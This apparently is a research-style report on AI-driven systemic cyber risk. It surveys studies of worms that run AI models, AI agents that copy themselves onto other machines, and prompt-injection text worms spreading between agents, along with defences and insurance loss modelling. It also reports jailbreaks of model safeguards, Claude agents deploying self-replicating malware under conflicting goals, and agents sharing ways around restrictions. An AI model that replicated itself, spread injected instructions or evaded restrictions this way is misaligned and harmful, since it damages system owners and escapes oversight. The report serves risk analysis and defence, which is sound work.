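AI could change how fast a worm spreads, how many machines it can infect and how hard it is to stop. The S-curve for WannaCry's growth had no term for defenders who clean infected machines. With that term, the equation is

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/K) − gI,

where I is the number of infected machines and K is the number that the worm is able to infect. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine infects r others per day, and defenders clean infected machines at a daily rate of g. If g is higher than r, the worm dies out, however large K is. Otherwise infections level off at K(1 − g/r).

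The equation assumes that a cleaned machine can be infected again, which is reasonable if the worm can try a different weakness next time. Once a machine was patched, WannaCry could no longer infect it, so K shrank as people installed the patch.

A worm that runs an AI model should spread more slowly than an ordinary worm (a lower r), because the model takes time to work out each attack. But it should be able to infect more machines in total (a larger K), and a single patch should reduce that total much less. Whether it does more damage overall therefore depends heavily on how quickly defenders notice it.

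### The Toronto and Cambridge worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports the most direct test of this idea. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions built a prototype worm and released it inside an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. They gave each machine at least one weakness common in company networks, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password.

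The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it could run the model there. Copies on weaker machines sent their requests for the model to machines with GPUs. Because the worm didn't need an account with an AI company, no such company could cut off its access to the model.

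The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues say it can use a new advisory within hours. When WannaCry spread, many machines were still vulnerable two months after the patch for the flaw it exploited.

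Single attacks often failed. The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but got administrator access in only 44%. About two-thirds of the failures at this stage came from faulty code for a suitable method of attack. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, puts the success rate of a complete attack at about 37%. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of five 90% of the time. The worm still missed 38% of the machines after a week, so either some machines were consistently hard to attack or it ran out of time.

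A better model would probably write code with fewer faults. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. But stronger models tend to need more hardware, so fewer infected machines could run them.

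The worm took about five days to reach half of the 33-machine network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. That is about four doublings from one machine, so the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 30 hours. WannaCry infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, around 25 times as fast.

In the equation above, a doubling time of 30 hours gives an r of about 0.56 per day. If defenders clean each infected machine after one day on average, g is 1 and the worm dies out. If they take ten days, g is 0.1 and about 82% of the machines it can infect stay infected. WannaCry's r was about 14 per day, so cleaning machines within a day would barely have slowed it. These figures are rough, since growth in such a small network slows early, but they suggest that defenders who notice a slow worm have a good chance of stopping it.

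The measured speed may also be too high. To run several experiments at once, the researchers let every copy of the worm use a shared pool of GPUs, so no copy had to set up the model on a machine it had just infected. They tested that step separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. A real worm that starts with one GPU might have to wait much longer for its model to answer.

### Can a model copy itself to another machine?

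Researchers at Fudan University had already studied the copying step alone. The commentary *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* reports that in their first study, two open-weight models made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of attempts, but it also notes gaps in the statistics. In a later test, a smaller model succeeded 70% of the time, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in.

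Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, also tested the break-in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent attacked a server that had one easily exploited flaw and no added defences. The agent had to find the flaw, steal login details, install a working model on the server and check that the model responded.

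| Model | Release | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. Counting them makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused in 4 of 40 runs, but GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82, so its success rate over all runs was about 15%. Opus 4.6 had no access to its own files, so it installed a Qwen model instead of copying itself. Its 81% therefore measures how well a strong model can spread a weaker one. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, so its 33% is more relevant to a worm that has to survive without an AI company's servers.

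Palisade also tested whether the copies could continue the attack. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy attacked one in Finland, and the next attacked one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, or under an hour per machine, which is much faster than the Toronto worm. But each copy already had the address of its next target, the flaws were easy to exploit, and every server had a powerful GPU.

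One successful chain doesn't mean that a worm would keep growing. If each copy makes n attempts before defenders remove it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of copies grows only if

np > 1.

In repeated tests with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, each of which had a different type of flaw. For the worm to keep spreading at a 6% success rate, each copy would need to survive for at least 17 attempts on average, compared with slightly more than three at 33%. A low success rate therefore would not stop the worm if nobody were looking for it, but could do so in a closely monitored network.

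### Running a model on household devices

Few computers have the GPUs that these experiments used. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves without such GPUs, across connected household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

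*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether cheap hardware can run a useful model. Researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and individually lacked the memory to hold it. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second.

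That is about 34,000 tokens a day. If one attack took 300 calls to the model and each answer had 300 tokens, the 15 boxes would need almost three days to generate the answers, not counting the time to process the prompts. Zhou and Freeman's expected doubling time of days is therefore plausible, though it may be too short for a worm that must infect 15 boxes before it can run one copy of its model.

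In another experiment, a small model with nine billion parameters set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. This ability would increase a worm's reach, because ordinary malware can run only on the kinds of device its makers prepared it for. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A worm that learns this way could spread faster over time.

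The researchers then tested the whole sequence on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was the only open-weight model to complete it. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

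The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains two limits on this result. The imitation devices had an open port that needed no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the success rate an upper bound. GLM-5.2 was also too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at the same rate.

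Very small models are still unreliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it three devices to control, and the model tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

A worm would have plenty of poorly protected devices to infect. Kimwolf, a network of devices under criminal control, had more than two million at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. 华尔街见闻 reports that the Anthropic researchers estimate this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model and together match about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The article puts the total at 80,000 tokens per second, though 133,000 copies at the measured speed would produce only about 52,000. Either way, two million infected devices would have less computing power than one small data centre, and their main advantage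 for an attacker is that nobody can switch them all off at once.

| | Speed | Reach | Effect of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Doubled about every 1.2 hours | More than 230,000 machines within a day | Closed the worm's way into a machine |
| Guan and colleagues | Half the network in about five days | 62% of 33 machines in seven days | Closes one of many routes |
| Air and colleagues, longest chain | Three servers in 2 hours 41 minutes | All three servers | Protects one server, as each had a different flaw |
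| Zhou and Freeman, imitation devices | Doubling time of days expected on real devices | All eight machines in four of five trials | A login on the open port would have closed the only route |

### Would real defences stop it?

All of these worms attacked machines that researchers had made easy to break into. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly comments on Palisade's work and compares such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly still thinks the research is valuable, but expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. The Toronto network was also flat, so every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say that even basic segmentation, dividing a network into separate parts, would greatly limit the worm.

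Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, made a stronger criticism of Anthropic's test. According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers used their own software to launch the AI programs, instructed them to spread, and targeted machines that required no login. Kurtzer concluded that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He is right that it shows nothing about breaking into protected devices or about whether a model would spread unprompted. But a criminal could also launch a worm and tell it to spread, and many household devices are badly protected. The test is more useful as evidence about setting up models on unfamiliar machines, which no earlier worm had to do.

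Another objection is that model files are large. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. The models in these tests were smaller. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. Copying it would take about seven minutes over a fast office network at one gigabit per second, or six hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Compression can make the file several times smaller, usually with some loss of quality.

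The Toronto design partly avoids the problem, because only the machines with GPUs need the model. But if defenders find and disconnect those machines, the other copies can't work out new attacks until the worm takes over another machine with a GPU. Only five of the 33 machines in the test counted as GPU machines, and many offices would have a smaller share. Guan and colleagues reply that millions of suitable GPUs have shipped over the past four years, and that ordinary consumer devices are getting better at running models.

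The Toronto worm also made no attempt to hide, and its makers deliberately gave it no tools for doing so. It left regular traces that security software could look for, such as the reuse of stolen passwords on one machine after another. Its makers warn that attackers might use the same reasoning ability to avoid detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It adds that defenders could still block the worm's routes by patching, isolating machines and cancelling stolen passwords.

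Patching also remains useful because the worm used no zero-days. A machine with every patch, no reused passwords and no configuration mistakes would have been safe from it. But defenders have to close every route into a machine, whereas closing one was enough to keep WannaCry out. Patching doesn't close some of those routes, such as default passwords.

### Has anyone seen such a worm outside a laboratory?

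Nobody appears to have found a worm that uses AI spreading outside a lab. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and Guan and colleagues have never run their prototype outside its isolated network. It is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI, but a worm that installs a model on its victims' machines would leave large files and keep their processors busy. If one had infected many well-monitored companies, somebody would probably have noticed. A small outbreak among TV boxes could be much easier to miss.

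The lack of real cases may partly reflect the work involved in building such a worm. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* says this still takes technical expertise, although each new infection costs the attacker almost nothing once the worm is released. Criminals also have simpler options, since ordinary malware was enough to build Kimwolf. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, reports that Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois considers people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat at present than AI systems that go rogue.

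A worm could also start without anyone planning it. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model control of separate machines and told each to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language. Claude agents in these tests deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The tests were designed to create conflict, so they don't show how often agents would do the same in ordinary work.

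### How large could an outbreak become?

The Toronto worm's reach matters most for how severe the largest event could be. WannaCry and NotPetya depended on a leaked elite exploit for Windows. The Toronto worm used only known weaknesses to infect most of a network that ran several operating systems. Many more attackers could afford such a worm because they would not have to pay for an elite exploit.

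However, the researchers had put a weakness on every machine, so the 62% is the share of vulnerable machines the worm could take over, not the share of all the world's computers. Suppose 10% of the world's two billion computers have a weakness the worm could use and are reachable from another infected machine. If the worm succeeded on 62% of those, it would infect about 124 million, more than the 73 million in the worst Lloyd's scenario. The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure.

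A worm that doubles every 30 hours would take at least 33 days to spread from one machine to 124 million. WannaCry, at its early pace, would have taken less than a day and a half. A month is long enough for defenders to study the worm, warn everyone and disconnect important systems, though probably too short for every organisation to fix its weaknesses. An event that does most of its damage within hours seems more likely to come from an ordinary worm with an elite exploit that AI helped to find. A worm that runs an AI model is more likely to cause a long event, in which organisations clean their machines and then are reinfected.

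No experiment has combined all the abilities a worm would need to spread further than earlier ones: breaking into well-defended machines, running on whatever hardware it finds there and continuing to spread while people try to remove it. Guan and colleagues tested spread through a network separately from installing the model on new GPUs. Palisade's agents broke into machines and installed the model, but the researchers chose the targets. Anthropic's worm got through an open port and relied on a model that ran elsewhere. The experiments also didn't measure financial damage, so they can't narrow the range of costs per infected machine in the WannaCry and Lloyd's scenarios.

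## Can malicious instructions spread from one AI agent to another?

Malicious text can spread from one AI agent to another without breaking into any machine, unlike the worms in the Toronto and Palisade experiments, which had to break into each one. If a prompt injection gets the agent that reads it to copy the text into its own messages or files, the next agent that reads the copy may do the same. Guan and colleagues distinguish their own worm, in which the model carries out the attacks, from worms made of text, in which the model is mainly the target and the means of transmission.

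Agents are built to read text and act on it, so a text worm can spread without the software flaw or weak password that an ordinary worm needs to get its code running on a machine. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, point out that every step, such as reading a message, saving a note or sending a reply, can fall within an agent's normal permissions. As with other prompt injections, no single patch removes the weakness.

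### What a text worm needs

An agent can spread a text worm only if it reads something outsiders can influence, such as email, web pages or a group chat, and can respond by writing a message, file or post that other agents read. An assistant that only summarises email for its owner can mislead that person, but it can't infect another agent.

A text worm lasts longer if the agent also saves the instructions. Many agents start each session with no memory of the last one and rely on files for continuity, so instructions that get into those files can take effect again after a restart. Zha and Wang therefore argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing. Traditional computer security focuses most on who can change a file, because reading one mainly threatens secrecy, but an agent that reads a hostile file may behave differently afterwards.

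Zha and Wang switched off an agent's abilities one at a time. Without messaging, the agent stayed infected with the malicious instructions but couldn't infect other agents. When it couldn't write files, it could still pass the instructions on but didn't keep them.

### From simulated email to real platforms

Researchers first demonstrated text worms in 2024. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes two early examples. Morris II spread between AI email assistants without any action by their users, and Prompt Infection spread between agents that worked together and exchanged messages. Both were demonstrated on simple test systems, at a time when few people had agents that could read and answer messages on their own.

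By 2026, researchers could test software that people used, such as OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026 and could connect to over 50 messaging services. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,250 trials on unmodified copies in a closed network. A trial succeeded only if the agent receiving the malicious instructions saved them, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. The success rate was 63% overall, ranging from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. No agent removed the instructions by itself.

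The instructions also spread along chains of up to five hops, the longest that Zhang and colleagues tested. Each hop succeeded 96% of the time when the instructions travelled inside an add-on for the agent, but 74% of the time when each agent had to write them out again, because the models' paraphrasing weakened them.

Zha and Wang tested three other platforms, which they don't name because the developers are still working on fixes. On each one, the instructions passed through a chain of three agents with no human action after the first message. The instructions also spread from one platform to another. The agents ran on a schedule to check for work, and the interval between runs largely determined how fast the instructions spread. Both models in the study followed the instructions every time, but the models were fairly old and the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

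OpenAI has found the same weakness in its own models. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the company's automated attack-testing system discovered text that made agents copy it into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI found this in June 2026 and published it in September. OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the text, but not a chain of agents passing it on.

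Other experiments found that spread depends heavily on the model and the setting. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed one infected agent in a team of six writing software together. Some models adopted even openly harmful goals, while others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, resisted the harmful goal the study used to compare models. When the infected agent could reach only one colleague, the goal rarely spread any further. The researchers also tested long chains of agents that met briefly in pairs. Harmful instructions could survive many handoffs, but agents with their own tasks often forgot to pass them on.

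A harmful plan could also spread without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats starting such a plan and joining one as separate events. In 20 simulated tasks, the four models in the main test took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal runs. When the researchers gave them a half-finished record of harmful work to continue, they did so in 40% to 95% of runs. An agent that rarely starts a harmful plan may therefore still join one. But the researchers presented the record as the agent's own earlier work, which is probably more persuasive than a message from an unfamiliar agent, and they didn't observe an outbreak.

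| Study | Agents | Spread | Persistence | Effect of defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs and chains on OpenClaw | 63% of trials, up to five hops | Survived all five restarts in 90 trials | Written rules cut success from 65% to 37% on four models, isolation cut it to zero |
| Zha and Wang | Chains on three platforms | Three agents per chain | Instructions stayed in saved files | New controls blocked every chain on the one platform tested |
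| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Team of six, and chains of pairs | Up to ten hops | Survived memory wipes between meetings | A short warning gave near-total immunity |
| Wu and colleagues | One agent at a time | Not tested | Not tested | Proposed but not tested |

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the early growth of a disease with the reproduction number R, the average number of people that one infected person infects. For AI agents, Wu and colleagues write it as

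R = (λ/γ) × q.

In this formula, λ is the number of agents that an infected agent contacts per day (not the yearly event rate), q is the chance that a contacted agent becomes infected, and γ is the daily rate at which infections end, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. An agent that contacts two others a day for three days, with a 25% chance of infecting each, has an R of 1.5. Cleaning the agent after one day would lower R to 0.5.

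When R is below one, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1/(1 − R) agents on average, which is two agents when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When R is above one, the outbreak may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until it starts to run out of susceptible agents.

Outbreak sizes have a very heavy tail when R is close to one. In the standard mathematical model, when R equals one, the chance that an outbreak exceeds n agents falls only in proportion to 1/√n, a tail index of 0.5. A long run of tiny outbreaks would therefore be weak evidence that a large one can't happen.

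Zhang and colleagues estimate that each infected OpenClaw agent would infect 2.0 to 4.2 others per round of contacts, depending on the model. The estimate assumes that every agent has five contacts per round, a number nobody has measured. In their simulation of 40,000 agents, infections level off at 95% to 97% of agents if people clean 5% of infected agents each round, and at 37% to 58% if they clean half. The simulation treats all agents as equally connected and equally easy to reinfect. Zhang and colleagues expect spread to be slower in practice, because real channels carry many other messages and people may notice odd requests.

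Fewer connections would lower R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects. At the average success rate of 63%, an infected agent has to reach at least 1.6 others on average for the worm to keep spreading. In the simulation, the worm dies out if each agent has only one contact per round and people clean half of the infected agents each round. Repeated contact raises R. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three attempts.

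Using a mix of models would also help limit the spread. Suppose each agent has five contacts, a share s of agents run MiniMax-M2.5, and the rest run a model that never passes the instructions on. R is then 5 × 0.84 × s, which is below one when s is less than about 24%. The mix has to include resistant models, and newer or more capable models aren't always resistant. In the paired chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

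People can lower R by reviewing an agent's messages before it sends them. Nolan (2025) describes an OpenAI safeguard that makes users confirm sensitive actions such as sending messages or making payments. To bring R below one, people would have to stop more than half of the copies of the malicious instructions if R is 2.0, and more than 76% if it is 4.2. But they may not keep checking. Zhang and colleagues found one OpenClaw user who abandoned the approval system because it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

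### Which defences stop the spread?

The studies disagree about whether written warnings work. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions, and the warning still worked when they searched for text that could get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the malicious instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that the most specific rules they could find in public guides still let 37% of attacks succeed. If each infected agent contacts five others, that gives an R of about 1.9. The two teams used different models, warnings and attacks, so a warning that works well in one system may fail in another.

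Limits on which commands an agent can run are better at preventing damage than at stopping malicious instructions from spreading. In the OpenClaw tests, these limits stopped all the harmful commands, but agents still saved the instructions and passed them on about 70% of the time, compared with 76% without limits. These agents do no immediate damage themselves but can infect others that have wider permissions.

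OpenClaw also has a sandbox that discards an agent's file changes at the end of each session. It prevented every lasting infection in the tests. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found online enabled the sandbox, though only 14 of the files they collected came from active installations. Such a sandbox may not stop an agent from copying text straight into its next message, since Zha and Wang's agents could pass instructions on without saving them.

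Other defences restrict what an agent can do with text from outsiders. McHugh and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system that prevents such text from determining which actions an agent takes. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a modest loss of usefulness. Prompt Infection proposes labelling text written by AI so that other agents do not treat it as instructions.

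Zha and Wang's defence tracks untrusted text and, once an agent has read any, stops that agent from taking risky actions such as messaging other agents. They proved that this prevents a worm from completing its cycle of saving, rereading and acting, provided the software tracks all untrusted text correctly. They say that ordinary work continued but give no measurements. The rule could seriously hinder an assistant whose job is to answer strangers' emails.

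### Has this happened outside a laboratory?

There seems to be no confirmed case of a text worm spreading widely between real agents. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen no sign of self-copying injections in real incidents. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for such injections on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had been very successful.

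Ordinary prompt injections have happened. McHugh and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in academic papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems. Any AI reviewer that reads such a paper may follow the instructions, but it does not pass them on. SalesBleed, a set of three flaws in Salesforce's AI agents, is similar. According to Cross, a poisoned web form could hijack an agent and steal customer data, but Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by August 19, 2026, before the security company Zenity Labs published them. One injection in a popular service could still harm many organisations without spreading between agents.

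A malicious add-on can also reach many agents without being a worm. If 1,000 people install it from the same marketplace, all 1,000 infections come from one source, and removing the add-on stops new ones. The add-on spreads itself only if infected agents get others to install it.

In the closest real cases, agents shared text with no attacker involved. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Wu and colleagues add that the agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also used a shared message board. These cases show that agents will read and use one another's text on a large scale, even when nobody has set them up to work together. They don't show that the text spread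 itself, because many agents may have found the same site independently or through the same task materials.

### Could a text worm become systemic?

Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* describes how a very large event could happen. An attacker spends months collecting email addresses and other places where people's AI assistants accept text, waits until enough people have connected an assistant, then attacks them all at once. Shared models would make this easier, because text that works on one copy of a model will often work on others. If most assistants depend on a few AI providers, the same text could work on a large share of them.

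Wide permissions would increase the damage an attack could do. Protecting only the most powerful agents isn't enough, because in one of Zha and Wang's tests, an infected agent with few permissions got a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's instructions. Agents may also have more contact than their owners realise. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate test environments in a popular coding-agent program could exchange data under the default settings.

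Malicious instructions could also spread quickly. If agents make contact once an hour and each infected agent infects two others each time, the number of infected agents triples every hour. That is faster than WannaCry, whose infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, though the hourly interval is only an assumption.

A worm that spread only through OpenClaw would probably be too small to rank among the largest cyber events. If it infected 95% of OpenClaw's 40,000 copies, and each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection (about $17,000), the total would be around $650 million. That would still be a systemic event, but smaller than WannaCry. Email assistants could eventually be a much larger target.

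The main reason to expect outbreaks to stay small for now is that agents have limited contact with each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that large networks of agents are still rare. On their simulated social network, text that had spread well in private conversations failed to spread, because agents trusted public posts less and unrelated posts diluted the message. The researchers had moderate success with one model, but only when they added ordinary malicious code. They call the overall risk real but currently limited.

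AI providers can also protect many agents at once by improving the model or filtering what it reads. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that OpenAI's automated tester found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI uses the results in training and says that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injections. If training reduced the spread of a text worm by the same factor, an R of 4.2 would fall to 0.7. This estimate is optimistic because direct injections come from the user's side of the conversation, while a worm arrives in emails and files. OpenAI now includes self-copying text in its training but has also described resistance to prompt injection as a hard, open problem.

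These protections are weaker for people who run their own agents. Salesforce could fix its service for every customer, but the owner of an OpenClaw agent has to install updates and change settings themselves. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer also have no provider to filter the text the model reads. The first large outbreak therefore seems more likely on a self-hosted platform than on a major company's email service.

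The risk could rise quickly as more people let assistants answer messages without approval. Suppose an infected assistant writes to 20 people, and each recipient's assistant has a 30% chance of becoming infected if it reads and answers email without approval. If 5% of recipients have such an assistant, R, the average number of assistants each infected one infects, is 0.3, and nearly every outbreak dies out after a few agents. If 20% do, R is 1.2, and the same text could keep spreading without the attacker needing a better model or a new flaw.

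## Could one failure or flaw hit thousands of organisations at once?

A fault in something that thousands of organisations share can hurt all of them on the same day, whereas a worm has to travel from one victim to the next and defenders can interrupt it. Insurers have long feared this kind of accumulation because insurance depends on most customers not having losses at the same time.

### The same average loss, a much worse year

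Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total is rarely far from that, and the insurer could pay every claim in at least 199 years out of 200 with $19 million.

Now suppose the only risk is a piece of software that all 1,000 companies use. It has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a failure would cost each company $1 million. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the software fails.

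Most real portfolios lie in between. In the middle row of the table, each company has a 0.9% chance of a loss of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance of a shared failure that costs every company $1 million.

| Cause of losses | Expected yearly claims | Median year | One-in-200 year | Chance of a year above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | $10 million | $10 million | $19 million | Practically none |
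| 90% separate, 10% shared | $10 million | $9 million | $18 million | 0.1% |
| All shared | $10 million | $0 | $1 billion | 1% |

The middle case is the most deceptive because losses in both an ordinary year and a one-in-200 year are slightly lower than they would be if all the losses were separate. An insurer could go for decades without any sign in its own claims that a single failure might bankrupt it.

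Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. If σ is the standard deviation of one customer's yearly loss, n is the number of customers and ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

If customers' claims are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of total claims falls from 31% of expected claims with 1,000 customers to 3% with 100,000. With a correlation of 0.01, it falls only from 104% to about 100%.

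Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for AI agents built on one model. Adding agents doesn't reduce the part of the average loss in the worst outcomes that is due to the shared model. In their theory, only preventing the failure or depending less on the model reduces it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) describes two flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers released fixes on October 21, but Amazon had seen attempts to exploit the flaws four days earlier. *NSA warns of critical website flaw* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Wikipedia and European government websites went offline. Within a week of the fixes, there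 had been millions of attack attempts.

The danger extends beyond websites. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) cites a warning from CyberCube that many products contain PHP without their owners knowing, and that the owners often can't fix it themselves. CyberCube links more than 600 technologies to the language. A company that patches its own servers promptly could therefore still be harmed through a supplier. Incidents through third parties are already common, and among organisations rated by Moody's, the share that had one rose from 19% in 2020 to 39% in 2025.

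But by early November, insurers had received few claims. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the cyber insurer Coalition, said that crashing a vulnerable server is easy but gaining control of it can take weeks or months. The insurance claim comes even later, when the attacker demands a ransom or steals data. An exploit that works on one version of PHP also tends to fail on others, and the vulnerable servers in Coalition's scans run dozens of versions. Coalition sells a risk-management platform as well as insurance, so it benefits when customers take such threats seriously. CyberCube also found that most of the public exploit code didn't work.

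This variety protects PHP users only while attackers are slow to adapt an exploit to each configuration. According to the security training company OffSec, researchers at Wiz used AI to do in a week what once took a top team months. Suppose there are 50 common configurations, each with 2% of the servers. A team that needs three months per configuration could reach 8% of the servers in a year, while a team that needs a week could reach all of them. Owners will patch many servers in the meantime, but variety slows patching too, since only about a third of identifiable PHP installations run versions that the fixes cover.

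CyberCube, Moody's and the ratings agency AM Best expect losses to emerge over a long period. Insurers call this a "long tail", which describes the timing of claims and is different from a heavy tail. Claims spread over a year can still share one cause, and if they do, they don't average out any better than claims that arrive together.

Some of the cost may never appear in claims data. Many organisations took systems offline to protect them, but cyber insurance doesn't automatically cover losses from a precautionary shutdown, the claims-management company Crawford warned in *Critical PHP flaws put cyber policy waiting periods and security conditions* (Recamara, 2026).

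AI could also change how much code organisations share. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum) predicts that AI-assisted programming will spread the same code libraries everywhere, so that each flaw in them affects more organisations. But AI could also reduce sharing, because programmers who can generate a small piece of code with little effort have less reason to import someone else's. Even then, if most programmers use the same few models, code they write separately could contain the same mistakes.

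### Cloud services, AI models and agents

Three companies controlled 70% of global cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to a study by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics summarised in *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital* (Hinton, 2026). If one of them failed, unrelated businesses could all lose their websites, payment systems and internal software. The CrowdStrike failure showed that one supplier's mistake can cost billions of dollars.

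A single breach of a cloud service can also expose many customers' data. The 2024 breach of Snowflake, a company that stores data for others, affected at least 100 of its customers. Matthew Berninger of Marsh McLennan told Actuarial Review that AI adds to this risk because companies gather large amounts of data in one place to train models.

More recently, organisations have also come to depend on AI models. If a provider goes offline, every product that sends requests to its models may stop working. If the provider releases a faulty version, thousands of organisations may make the same mistake at once. Berninger compares using a provider's model to going to a shop, which may be closed, and downloading a model to having something delivered to your house. A downloaded model keeps working when its developer goes offline, but any hidden flaw is inside each user's own systems, and the developer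 can't remove it from all of them.

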